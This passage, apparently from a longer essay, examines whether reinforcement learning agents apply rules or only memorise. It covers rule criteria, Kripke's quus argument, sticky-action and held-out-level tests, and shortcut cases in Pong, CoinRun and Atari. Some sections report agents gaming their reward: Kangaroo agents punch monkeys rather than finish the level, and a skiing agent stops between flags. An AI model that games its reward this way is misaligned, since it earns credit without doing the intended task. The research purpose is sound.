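| 8. Training in one field helps in another where the same rule holds | Yes | Train on keys and doors, then on keys and boxes, and compare with an untrained network and with one trained on something unrelated |

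Several of these tests are easy to run badly. For the first criterion, the researcher has to count unfamiliar views rather than new layouts, because the DoorKey agent sees only its surroundings, and a layout it has never seen may consist entirely of views it has seen many times. For the fourth, the researcher has to use errors, because response times are uninformative when a network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic for every decision.

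Hahn and Chater question how strongly some of the criteria support rule use, even in people. A learner that relies on similarity could also perform equally well on old and new items if it stores the old ones in an abstract enough form. The fifth criterion is weak for a similar reason, since an abstract description shared by two problems could make the second one easier without any rule. On the third criterion, children who say "goed" seem to have extended a rule to an exception, but models based on stored examples also over-extend patterns, and arguably so do networks without rules. The fourth criterion depends on which rules the researcher has in mind, since one theory may need three rules for a problem that another handles with one. People who think aloud sometimes report rules that they did not follow.

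Hahn and Chater conclude that no single test is decisive but that several pointing the same way can be persuasive. This is harder to achieve for agents, because only four of the eight tests apply without changes, and at least two of those, the first and the eighth, depend on how well the network recognises a key. A network that recognises keys well might pass both and still respond to each kind of situation separately.

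Extrapolation, a test outside the list, gives a clearer result. Suppose people learn to press a button for longer the larger a shape is, and then see a shape larger than any before. If they press longer than they ever have, they are not copying the response to the nearest stored example. Hahn and Chater consider this strong evidence against an explanation based on similarity. But it is not evidence for a rule, because a network with one input and one output would also extend the pattern.

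### Why behaviour cannot fix the rule

These difficulties have a common source, which the philosopher Saul Kripke made vivid in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All their past answers fit addition. They also fit an invented operation that Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

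Asked for 68 + 57, a person who has been adding should answer 125, and a person who has been "quadding" should answer 5. Nothing in the earlier answers shows which operation the person had in mind. Applied to an agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Observers only ever have a finite record of what an agent does.
2. For any finite record, infinitely many rules agree with the whole of it and differ on other cases.
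3. Behaviour counts against a rule only where the agent does something that the rule does not predict.
4. So the record never singles out the rule that the agent applies.

Any finite set of tests is logically consistent with more than one rule. Every test on the three grid sizes Garrido-Merchán used fits both "fetch the key first" and "fetch the key first on grids up to 16 × 16, and otherwise turn left forever". Testing on a larger grid could rule out the second rule, but one could then write another that differs from the first only on still larger grids.

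The usual reply is that the rivals are absurd. People who give this reply reject the third premise, because they count a rule's complexity against it even when its predictions are right. People do seem to reason this way. Tenenbaum mentions "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", a hypothesis that the four examples allow but his participants ignored. But the reply works only if whatever is simple for an observer is also simple for the thing observed. A person would find "go to the green square" an obvious rule and "go to the bottom-right corner" an odd substitute, yet the corner may be easier to learn for a network trained with the goal always there. Quine adds a further problem. The grammarian could pick the simplest grammar if all its rivals were hopelessly complicated, but Quine's two grammars are in dispute because both are manageable.

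For an agent, a second reply is possible, which disputes the first premise. A researcher can reset a person's situation only roughly, and the person remembers the earlier trials. A network can be copied and placed in any state as often as necessary. In a small world, the researcher can even try every state. For example, an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid has 31,584 states if the goal stays in the corner, the wall can be in any of four columns and the door in any of six rows, and the agent never puts the key down. This counts the positions of the agent and key, the four directions the agent can face, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. A computer can go through these states quickly, and the resulting record leaves no hidden exception in that world. It still does not cover larger grids, and a video game has far too many possible screens for any such check.

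Even a complete record does not solve Quine's problem. His two grammars agree on every sentence, so no number of sentences can distinguish them. Likewise, no record of actions can distinguish two mechanisms that choose the same action in all 31,584 states. The third reply accepts this conclusion about behaviour and adds another kind of evidence. A researcher can intervene on the network's activations, and two mechanisms that always act alike can respond differently. This also goes some way towards meeting Quine's demand, because it provides a publicly observable circumstance in which two otherwise equivalent agents would behave differently.

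Kripke would not accept that examining an agent's internals settles whether it follows a rule. He argues that no fact about a person, inner or outer, makes it true that they meant plus rather than quus, so the problem is not just a lack of evidence. People's dispositions to answer can't be that fact, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. An instruction in the mind, such as "count both heaps together", can't be either, because it is also open to a deviant reading. He also discusses machines such as calculators, which are finite and can break down. Calling a calculator's answer a malfunction requires appealing to what its designer intended.

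This objection has some force against a trained network. If a pattern of activations appears whenever the agent has no key, it might stand for "no key" or for something else that coincided with it in every test. More tests can rule out some alternatives but never all of them. Hahn and Chater set Kripke's problem aside because it threatens all of cognitive science, not just theories about rules, and a researcher who studies networks can reasonably do the same.

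The idea of a mistake matters less here than it does for people. Nobody wrote the rule into the network, so there is no designer's rule that would make a wrong turn a malfunction. The claim that an agent applies "fetch the key first" describes what its mechanism does and over what range. If the agent doesn't go for the key first in one odd layout, the mechanism doesn't cover that layout, and the claim should be narrowed to exclude it.

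### Three hard cases

The definition of "applying" can be tested on mechanisms that behave perfectly and yet seem to lack a rule.

The first is a complete lookup table, an agent that stores the correct action for each of the 31,584 states. It conforms to the object rule everywhere. If a planning program computed the entries, the agent acts correctly even in states it has never visited. But each entry stands for one complete state, so the missing key is recorded separately in thousands of entries and no single entry stands for "no key". Changing one entry changes only the action in that state. In Hahn and Chater's scheme the agent is a memory bank, and by the definition here it conforms to the rule without applying it.

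One could merge all table entries in which the agent has no key and the key is directly ahead, keeping only those two facts. Repeating this step would shrink the table to a few general entries, much like the eight productions for DoorKey. In *Understanding "Rules"*, Hahn and Chater describe a concise formula and an endless table without any pattern as two extremes of a continuum. There is no exact point at which the table starts to contain rules, but one can measure how many states share one condition.

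A nearest-neighbour agent is harder to judge because its behaviour depends on how it measures similarity. It stores views from training together with the actions that worked, and in a new view it repeats the action from the most similar stored one. Suppose the measure counts matching cells in the 7 × 7 view. MiniGrid shows a carried key in only one of the 49 cells, the one where the agent stands. Two views of the same locked door, one with the key in hand and one without, then match in 48 cells, so the agent is likely to copy the wrong action. Irrelevant features are a general problem for such methods, and Hahn and Chater cite a result that the number of stored cases needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features.

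Suppose the agent has a very good similarity measure that considers only whether it has the key, whether the door is open and where the relevant object lies. Every view in which the agent lacks the key and the key is straight ahead is then equally close to the stored example of that kind, and the agent picks up the key in all of them. Hahn and Chater might still call this similarity, since the agent compares cases, but by the definition used here it applies a rule. The measure extracts the condition "no key" from the view, and reversing that one feature would change the agent's action. The measure's designer, or the training that shaped it, put the rule in the measure.

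Stored examples may still differ from an explicit rule in how errors spread. Hahn and Chater suggest a test for this that they believe nobody had tried. A person who misremembers a rule should make errors everywhere the rule applies, whereas a person who misremembers one example should make errors only on similar cases. Researchers can test an agent in the same way by deliberately corrupting what it has stored. If the nearest-neighbour agent stores hundreds of views, corrupting one affects only a few new cases. If it stores one example for each kind of situation, corrupting one affects that whole kind, so the example functions as a rule.

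The last case is a bundle of heuristics. Suppose a network contains 48 separate links, one for each cell in the agent's view where the key can appear, excluding the agent's own cell. Each link triggers one turn or step, and together they bring the agent to any key it can see. The agent then behaves exactly as it would if it applied the single rule "if the subgoal is in view, take the next step towards it".

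Each link has a condition and an action, so the agent does apply 48 narrow rules, but it has no condition that all the cases share. This matters where training was uneven. If the key never appeared in the far left corner of the view, the bundle has no link for that corner and the agent may walk past the key. A rule about keys in general would cover the corner without extra training. If the researcher then trains the agent on that corner alone, the bundle gains one link and its other responses need not change.

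A bundle and a rule set also settle conflicts differently. A rule set includes a way of deciding which rule acts, such as the ranking that stops the DoorKey production system from shutting the door it has just opened. In a bundle, each link adds to the score of some action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The totals usually favor the right action because training has balanced the links for the situations that occurred. In a new combination of situations, several weak links can together produce an action that none of them would justify alone. The distinction is again one of degree, since a network can hold a general condition for keys and a loose bundle for doors.

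### Three conditions

These cases suggest what to ask of any claim that an agent applies a particular rule. The claim should name the rule and the range of situations it is supposed to cover, and then meet three conditions:

1. The rule covers cases that the agent did not meet in training, and the agent acts as the rule says in those cases.
2. The network represents the rule's condition. Some pattern in its activations goes with the condition across the whole range, in views that otherwise have little in common.
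3. That representation produces the action, so that changing it changes the action as the rule predicts.

Behaviour alone can test the first condition, provided that the new cases are new to the network and not just to the researcher. A complete lookup table may meet this condition but fails the second. Testing the second condition requires a probe, and testing the third requires an intervention.

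The third condition can also be met in part. A network may have two routes to the same action, one through the rule's condition and one through habit, so that changing the rule's condition alters its behaviour in some rooms but not others. In that case, it makes sense to report the share of situations in which the change has the predicted effect. The three conditions apply to one rule at a time, so an agent can meet all of them for "get the key first" and fail the first for "go to the green square".

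## Memorised behaviour

A rule must at least cover cases that the agent did not meet in training. Memorised behaviour does not do this, and it takes two forms. An agent can replay a sequence of actions regardless of what it observes. It can also use its observations but respond correctly only to situations it has met before. In DoorKey, this second kind of agent would recover from a wrong turn in a layout it had trained on, but would fail in a new layout.

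Researchers test for replay by disturbing the agent's actions during play. They test for dependence on familiar situations by running the agent on levels held out of training. An agent can pass one test and fail the other.

### Sticky actions

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the software in which many researchers train agents on Atari games, nearly every game therefore starts in the same state, and the same actions always have the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. The Brute stores every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time on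 45 of 55 games.

To expose such agents, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions. At each step the environment either carries out the action that the agent has chosen, a_t, or repeats the action it carried out the step before, A_{t−1}:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set ς to 0.25 and compared the Brute with DQN (deep Q-network), a neural network that learns action values from the screen. Average scores were as follows:

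| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN lost 11% on Asterix and almost nothing in the others. The randomness has to continue throughout the game. If the tester only adds a random number of idle steps at the start, the rest of the game is still predictable, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well.

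A repeat harms a stored sequence only where the sequence changes from one action to another. If a DoorKey route has eight such changes, each with a 0.75 chance of happening on time, the probability that all eight do is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. In the other 90% of runs, the agent turns too late or reaches for a key that is not in front of it, and the remaining actions no longer match its position.

DQN's scores are good evidence that its actions depend on the screen, but they provide little evidence of how it would act on unfamiliar screens. A repeated action usually moves the player only slightly, to a place much like those DQN encountered in training.

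### Memorising levels despite the randomness

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that sticky actions can fail to expose memorisation. Its agents moved through grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The best possible score in every maze was 2.1. The researchers trained agents on sets of 10 to 10,000 mazes and tested them on others from the same generator. In the simplest type of maze, the best agents scored 2.1 in training regardless of the number of mazes. On the test mazes, they scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

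A second experiment made general learning impossible. In each training maze, every object's reward had a 50% chance of being reversed. The reversals were fixed for each maze but differed between mazes, so an agent could score well only by memorising individual mazes. With 1,000 mazes, agents still reached 2.0 in training but scored −0.1 on test mazes. With 10,000 mazes, their training score fell to 1.2, which suggests that the network was running out of capacity.

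Zhang and colleagues then tested agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. Agents that did badly on new mazes still scored highly in these tests. They had evidently learned which objects to seek in each maze and could reach them from many positions, which an agent repeating a fixed sequence of actions could not do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, cope automatically with the small displacements that a repeated action causes. Adding the same randomness during training did not prevent memorisation.

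A disturbance can make an agent fail even in a familiar maze if it pushes the agent onto a route it normally takes to a different goal. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents with memory of earlier observations in a small maze. A green or purple signal at the start told the agent which of two goals to reach, after which it saw only its own location. The quickest routes to the two goals need not overlap, so an agent that always takes one route for green and another for purple can forget the signal and rely on its location. During testing, ice in the middle of the maze made agents slide from one route to the other, and their average return dropped.

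These agents did respond to what they observed, and they were in the maze they had trained in. But they lacked recent experience of being on the green route after a purple signal. Random movement would have produced that combination early in training, but it became rare as the agents settled on their routes. A "situation already met" therefore has to include both the agent's location and whatever part of the past matters for its next action.

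### How many levels CoinRun needed

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels an agent must see before memorising them stops being an effective strategy. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts on the far left, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. A number called a seed determines each level, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. They trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on a new level in every episode. Every agent played 256 million steps, and its final score is an average over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times for each of two networks, one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one.

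The table gives a selection of the scores, in per cent of levels solved:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

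The deeper network scored within two points of its training score on new levels after training on 4,000 levels, while the small one did so only after 16,000. The number of levels needed to prevent memorisation therefore depends on the network, even within one game. After training on 100 levels, both networks did almost equally badly on new ones, so the deeper network's advantage appeared only with more varied training.

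The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues trained a network with memory on random mazes in which it saw the 9 × 9 cells around it, much as the DoorKey agent sees 7 × 7 cells ahead. A network trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, it solved 99% and 87%, and the gap closed only at about 128,000.

In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to easy levels among those added, where agents could learn skills that also helped on hard levels. If so, skills learned from enough varied levels can earn a higher score than memorisation, even on the training levels.

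Adding randomness during training improved CoinRun agents' performance on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting. This is consistent with the maze experiments, in which random starts improved test scores a little. Randomness in training can make a network's behaviour more general in some games, but an agent that performs well under randomness may still have memorised its levels.

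### Findings since then

Testing on held-out levels became routine with Procgen, a set of sixteen games that includes a version of CoinRun. Under its standard protocol, researchers train agents on 200 easy or 500 hard levels and test them on levels drawn from the full range. PPO agents show significant gaps between training and test scores in all sixteen games, according to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023).

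Smaller grid worlds give similar results. In *Latent learning* (2025), agents trained on 100 maps did much worse on the tests than agents trained on 3,072. The mazes in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) were completely hidden, so an agent saw only its own position. Agents with memory learned 128 training mazes, but they never did better than an untrained network on new ones. Training did not produce a systematic search, which would have worked in any maze.

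Standard Atari training now includes sticky actions, where the environment repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. This has not been enough to produce the behaviour designers want. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents trained this way still lose much of their score on simplified versions of their games.

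Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends comparing a low test score with the score of a player who presses buttons at random on the same levels. One of the eight games he examined, heist, is a relative of DoorKey in which the agent collects keys to open the locks between it and a gem. After 25 million steps on 200 levels, agents scored 6.94 on the training levels, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels, their score was indistinguishable from random play at 8 million steps (2.88 against 3.15) and did not improve with the longer training. Whatever these agents had learned about keys and locks apparently did not help them on other levels. However, the preprint covers a small training budget, and agents with more training or more levels might do better.

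### Drones that learn one track

Drone racing shows the same problem in a physical skill. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained some policies on a single track and others on tracks that kept changing. Each policy received the drone's orientation and velocity, its own previous action, the next gate's position relative to the drone, and the following gate's position relative to the next gate. These inputs contain enough information for a general rule about flying through gates.

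Policies trained on one track did not seem to learn such a rule. Green and colleagues write that these policies "appear to collapse into implicit trajectory tracking", meaning that each policy finds one good path and sticks to it, even though it was given no path to follow. In one test, the researchers added a gate to a figure-of-eight track, exactly on the path the policy already flew. The drone cleared the new gate, became unstable and crashed. In another, a policy on an unfamiliar track turned the wrong way at the first gate, in the direction its training track had required.

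The added gate also helps to identify the form of memorisation. A drone blindly replaying its actions would have flown through the gate unharmed, because its path was still correct. This drone crashed because its policy responded to the gate positions, and the extra gate produced a combination it had never seen. There were only a few tests, but they are consistent with an agent that reacts correctly only in familiar situations.

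For the varied training, the researchers generated tracks by drawing a smooth closed curve through random points and placing gates along it. The policy trained on 96 copies of the simulator in parallel, and a track was likely to give way to a new one once the policy's return on it stopped changing. The researchers tested all policies on 40 unseen tracks, 25 times each, and counted a run as a success if the drone completed at least one lap without crashing:

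| Training | Success on unseen tracks |
|---|---|
| One track | 0.0% |
| Earlier method that adapts the layout of the training tracks | 2.4% |
| Varied tracks, exact measurements as input | 69.8% |
| Varied tracks, camera images with some measurements as input | 60.8% |

On four well-known tracks, the policy trained on varied tracks was about 15% slower than specialists each trained on the track being tested. It was still 38% faster than the earlier method on the three tracks that method could finish.

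The comparison somewhat favours the varied policy, because 31 of the 40 test tracks came from the generator that produced its training tracks. But people designed the other nine, including the four well-known tracks, and the policy completed all four with a real drone. The choice of training tracks mattered as well as their number. When the researchers placed gates at random instead of along a curve, the combined score for success and speed fell by half. Green and colleagues have not tested moving gates or kinds of track very different from those in training.

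### What the tests predict for the key-and-door agent

The two tests can be applied to the four DoorKey mechanisms described earlier. The agent again trains on a limited number of layouts with the goal always in the same corner. One test adds sticky actions on the training layouts, and the other uses new layouts from the same generator.

| Mechanism | Sticky actions | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sequence | fails in about nine runs out of ten | fails |
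| Table of cells | usually reaches the goal, unless a repeat takes it to a cell that training did not cover | fails |
| Key, door, then corner | reaches goal | reaches goal |
| Rule about objects | reaches goal | reaches goal |

Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, can distinguish an agent that has memorised a sequence of actions from one that has learned some other behaviour. Testing on new layouts can also detect an agent that has memorised which action to take in each cell. Neither test can distinguish a habit of going to the corner from a rule based on the object.

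The table simplifies what can happen after the agent opens the door. When the agent then chooses to move forward, the environment may repeat the toggle and shut the door, leaving it closed but unlocked. The eight productions written earlier for DoorKey have conditions for a locked door and an open door, but none for this case. An agent that followed them would keep walking into the closed door. This would happen in about one run in five, since a second repeat would reopen the door. The agent would fail the test despite applying rules throughout, because its rules do not cover a closed, unlocked door.

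### What a pass rules out

An agent that solves most held-out layouts cannot be replaying action sequences from training, because a sequence that fetches the key in one layout generally misses it in another. This argument holds only if the layouts are new, and different seeds do not guarantee that. On an 8 × 8 grid with four possible columns for the wall and six rows for the door, there are only 360 arrangements of wall, door and key. If an agent trains on 1,000 random seeds, about nine in ten new seeds will repeat an arrangement from training, differing at most in the agent's starting position. The tester should therefore hold out arrangements instead of seeds.

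The argument also holds only if no single sequence of actions works on most levels of the game. In CoinRun, running right and jumping at intervals may well be enough on easy levels. Keshari found that even random play earns 3.28 on new levels of the Procgen version, where the coin is worth 10. The score of the best fixed sequence would be a stricter baseline than random play.

Even a perfect result on new levels does not show that the agent applies a rule. New levels from the same generator have all the regularities of the training levels, so an agent can pass by relying on one of them, for example by heading for the corner. In CoinRun's standard levels the coin is always at the far right, and some trained agents still go there after a tester has moved it. An agent that had memorised a separate response to each position of the key in its view would also pass if training had covered every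 position that occurs.

### What a failure leaves open

Failing a held-out test does not prove that the agent memorised everything. In the 2025 paper *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent without planning did well on its 50 training tasks and badly on new ones. The paper presents memorisation only as the likely explanation, and two others are possible.

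An agent can fail on new levels because of how the tester chooses actions from its policy. The tester can sample actions according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In miner, another Procgen game, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when actions were sampled and 0.60 when the most probable action was always taken, while random play scored 1.17. The weights were identical, so someone who tested only with the most probable action would have concluded that the agents had learned nothing general.

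The agent may also apply a rule that is too narrow. Suppose the key happened to be in view at the start of every training layout. An agent could learn to go to any key it sees, wherever it is, but never learn to look around for one. On new layouts it would succeed when the key was in view at the start and fail otherwise. If the key began out of view in half of them, the agent would score about 50%. An agent that had memorised its training layouts would score the same if half of the new layouts happened to closely resemble them. The researcher can tell the two apart by checking which layouts each agent solves. The agent with the narrow rule should succeed in every layout where the key began in view and fail in all the others, while the memorising agent's success should depend only on how closely a layout resembles one from training.

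## Rules other than the intended one

An agent that heads for the bottom-right corner of every DoorKey layout will pass a test on new layouts as long as the goal stays there. It has learnt a general rule rather than memorised the layouts, but the rule is not the one its designers wanted. A shortcut is a rule that earns reward in training by relying on a cue, here the corner, that only happened to coincide with success during training. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a collection of altered Atari games, describes shortcut learning as the exploitation of superficial correlations in the training data, and adds that reinforcement learning researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation.

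The corner agent could meet all three conditions for applying a rule, although the word "shortcut" can suggest something less. It acts on "once the door is open, go to the bottom-right corner" in layouts it has never seen. It may represent the condition, an open door, in the same way across all of them, and that representation may cause the turn towards the corner. The three conditions don't depend on what the designers intended, so whether an agent applies a rule is a separate question from whether the rule is the intended one.

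The training reward does not favour the intended rule over another rule that produces the same behaviour. If the goal is a green square that is always in the corner, "go to the green square" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward. People prefer the first rule because they know what goals are for.

### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and each player scores when the other misses. The agent moves one paddle up and down, and the game's program moves the other. The obvious rule for the agent is to keep its paddle level with the ball.

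Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a different rule. Instead of working directly from the screen, some of their agents received a list of objects and their positions, computed relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and chose actions with a human-readable decision tree. The tree for Pong contained conditions on the ball, but in the situation the researchers examined, the agent moved up because of the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's. They concluded that the agent was largely ignoring the ball's position.

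This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, where 1 would mean that either height could be calculated exactly from the other. Unlike the paddle, the ball flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

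The researchers then hid the opponent's paddle from the trained agents, but the paddle kept playing. They ran the same test on ordinary deep networks that take the screen image as input. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, working from the screen | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
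| Decision tree with all objects as input | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
| Decision tree trained without the opponent as input | 17.5 | still plays |

Random play scores −20.7 and a human reference player 14.6. The three agents score almost the same in ordinary Pong, so the scores alone give no reason to suspect that two of them depend on the wrong paddle. The third agent shows that an agent can play well from the ball alone, so hiding the opponent does not make the game unplayable.

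All of these agents trained with sticky actions, which disrupt stored sequences but leave the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle intact.

Hiding the opponent's paddle removes the cue, but it also produces a screen with one paddle, which no agent had seen in training, so a network might fail simply because the picture is strange. The "lazy enemy" version avoids part of this problem. In it, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball. Both paddles stay on the screen and look normal, and the opponent is easier to beat, but its paddle no longer indicates the ball's height while the ball flies towards the agent. Agents did worse in this version too, and *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a summary of the TU Darmstadt group's work, adds that they chose counterintuitive actions.

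The evidence is strongest for the decision tree, because the tree chooses the action and contains a condition on the opponent's paddle. By the standard used here, that agent applies a rule about paddles. The two altered games are evidence that the deep networks depend on the opponent, but they do not show exactly how. A sharper test would record where the network moves its paddle when the ball is high and the lazy opponent is low. An agent that follows the opponent should move down, while one that is merely confused should move in no consistent direction.

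### What the importance maps showed

Before hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong, Delfosse and colleagues had checked the deep networks with importance maps, a common method that colours the parts of the screen that most influence a network's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a player who watches the ball and aims past the opponent. Yet the same networks could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

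The maps were not necessarily wrong. A network could use the ball's horizontal position to decide when to move and the height of the opponent's paddle to decide where to move, and a map would then highlight both. Importance maps show where influential information is, but not how the network uses it, so they would highlight much the same pixels for "move level with the ball" as for "move level with the opponent while the ball is in flight."

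People who see the ball highlighted also tend to fill in the rest of the rule from their own knowledge of the game. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps can mislead people about why an agent acts as it does. The two rules gave different results in the altered games but not in the maps.

### The coin that moved

Another well-known case comes from CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right end of a level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. Delfosse and colleagues, who discuss the experiment as a forerunner of their own, report that the agents went to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

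Testing on held-out levels could not have revealed this. Every new level also had its coin at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same result.

The agents kept their skills when the coin moved, since reaching the end of an unfamiliar level still requires jumping over gaps and avoiding obstacles at the right moment. Only their choice of destination failed to carry over. This failure is more informative than a general collapse in performance, which could have many causes, because an agent that competently travels to the wrong place has probably learnt where to go from the wrong cue.

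The score is a poor measure in this test because an agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin on its way and earn the reward by accident. The tester therefore needs to place the coin off the usual path or record whether the agent leaves that path to get it.

### When the reward favours the other rule

Agents can also learn an unintended rule because it earns more reward than the intended one. This is not a shortcut in the sense used here. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because this earns more reward than climbing. Their object-based agents scored 2,777 this way, close to the human reference score of 3,035, without completing the level.

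These agents behave this way in the game they trained on, and no cue has misled them. Training on more varied levels would not necessarily help, because punching would earn rewards on those levels too. The researchers instead added a reward for moving towards the joey, and agents then completed the level.

Such repairs can go wrong in the same way. For a skiing game, the researchers added a reward for being close to the two flags that mark a gate. The agent learnt to stop between the flags, so they had to add a second reward for speed.

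The remedy for unintended behaviour depends on its cause. If the behaviour appears in the training game and earns at least as much reward as the intended behaviour, as with punching monkeys, the reward is at fault. If it appears only after something has changed, as with going to the corner, the training situations did not distinguish the intended rule from the one the agent learned.

### Why researchers made Atari games easier

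The tests on Pong and CoinRun each covered one game, and someone had to suspect a particular cue before testing it. Blüml and colleagues looked for the problem more broadly, using altered versions of many Atari games. Most earlier robustness tests had made games harder. A lower score on a harder game is difficult to interpret, because people also do worse when a game gets harder, even if they have learnt the right rule. Blüml and colleagues therefore made the games easier.

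The reasoning behind this choice can be written out:

1. In the easier game, the intended rule earns at least as much as it did in the original.
2. An agent that applies the intended rule, and still recognises when its condition holds, should therefore score at least as well.
3. The agent scores much worse.
4. So either it does not apply the intended rule, or it no longer recognises the condition.

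The last step leaves two possibilities, and much of the dispute about the study comes down to which of them holds.

The HackAtari software alters a game by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. An Atari 2600 keeps everything that changes during a game, such as the positions of cars or paddles, in 128 bytes of working memory, and the game's program draws the screen from these values. To stop an opponent's paddle, for example, HackAtari can keep writing the same number into the location that stores the paddle's height. The rest of the program runs as before, so the altered game mostly looks like the original. The 2024 collection contained 50 such variations on 16 games.

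One simplification is to Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. In the easier version no cars drive, so the player only has to walk across. Another simplification is the lazy opponent in Pong. Agents failed at both of these easier games.

A rule that works in a hard game can be useless in an easier one. For example, an agent might learn to step into the road just after a car has passed, because the gap behind a car is safe. On an empty road, that agent would wait at the kerb for a car that never comes. Nobody has established that the Freeway agents follow this rule.

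### How much the agents lost

Blüml and colleagues tested agents trained with several learning methods and kinds of network, and report that the agents systematically performed far worse on the simplified games.

A huge drop does not have to mean that an agent now plays badly by human standards. Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale that sets random play to 0 and a human reference player to 100:

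$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The deep network that scored 16.4 in ordinary Pong has a human-normalized score of 105, where 100 is the reference player's score. On some games, agents reach several times the human score. An agent that falls from 500 to 250 when a game is altered still plays far better than the reference player, but the drop is a sign that half of its earlier success depended on something the alteration removed.

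An agent's score after the simplification indicates how well it plays, and the drop from its earlier score indicates how much of its earlier play relied on features that the simplification changed. An agent that had learnt only useless habits could not stay above the human level, so a score that remains above that level would be evidence that the agent had learnt something useful. That doesn't show that the agent applies the intended rules, because an agent can play faster and more precisely than a person while relying on the wrong cue.

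### The comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues also compare the agents with people, who do not show such drops on the simplified games. This supports the assumption that the altered games are no harder than the originals.

If participants play the original game before the easier version, some of any improvement could come from practice. Having half of them start with the easier version would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the change to the game.

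People who read instructions also start with information that the agents lack, such as the aim of a game or what has changed in an altered version.

For example, an agent that learnt Freeway from reward alone was never told that the aim is to cross the road, and it is not told that the cars have stopped. A person who reads these two facts knows what to do without further learning.

People also bring a lifetime of knowledge to a game. Someone who sees Freeway for the first time already knows that cars are dangerous, that roads have two sides and that an empty road is safer than a busy one. The agent starts with random weights and is trained on one game. If a person adapts in seconds and the agent fails, the cause may be the person's prior knowledge rather than a difference in how the two learn.

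This objection is sound against a claim about learning ability, but much weaker against the claim that the agents use the wrong cues, because that claim does not depend on the comparison with people. The first step of the argument above assumes only that the game became no harder for a player who applies the intended rule. This is obvious for an empty road, but for less obvious alterations the human scores matter, and so do the conditions under which people played.

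Prior knowledge also explains why people settle on the intended rule. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so a person has as little evidence as the agent that the ball matters and the paddle does not. The person follows the ball because of what they know about balls. The designers arguably rely on the player's background knowledge to select the rule, even though the agent they test has none.

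### Agents with readable rules lost score too

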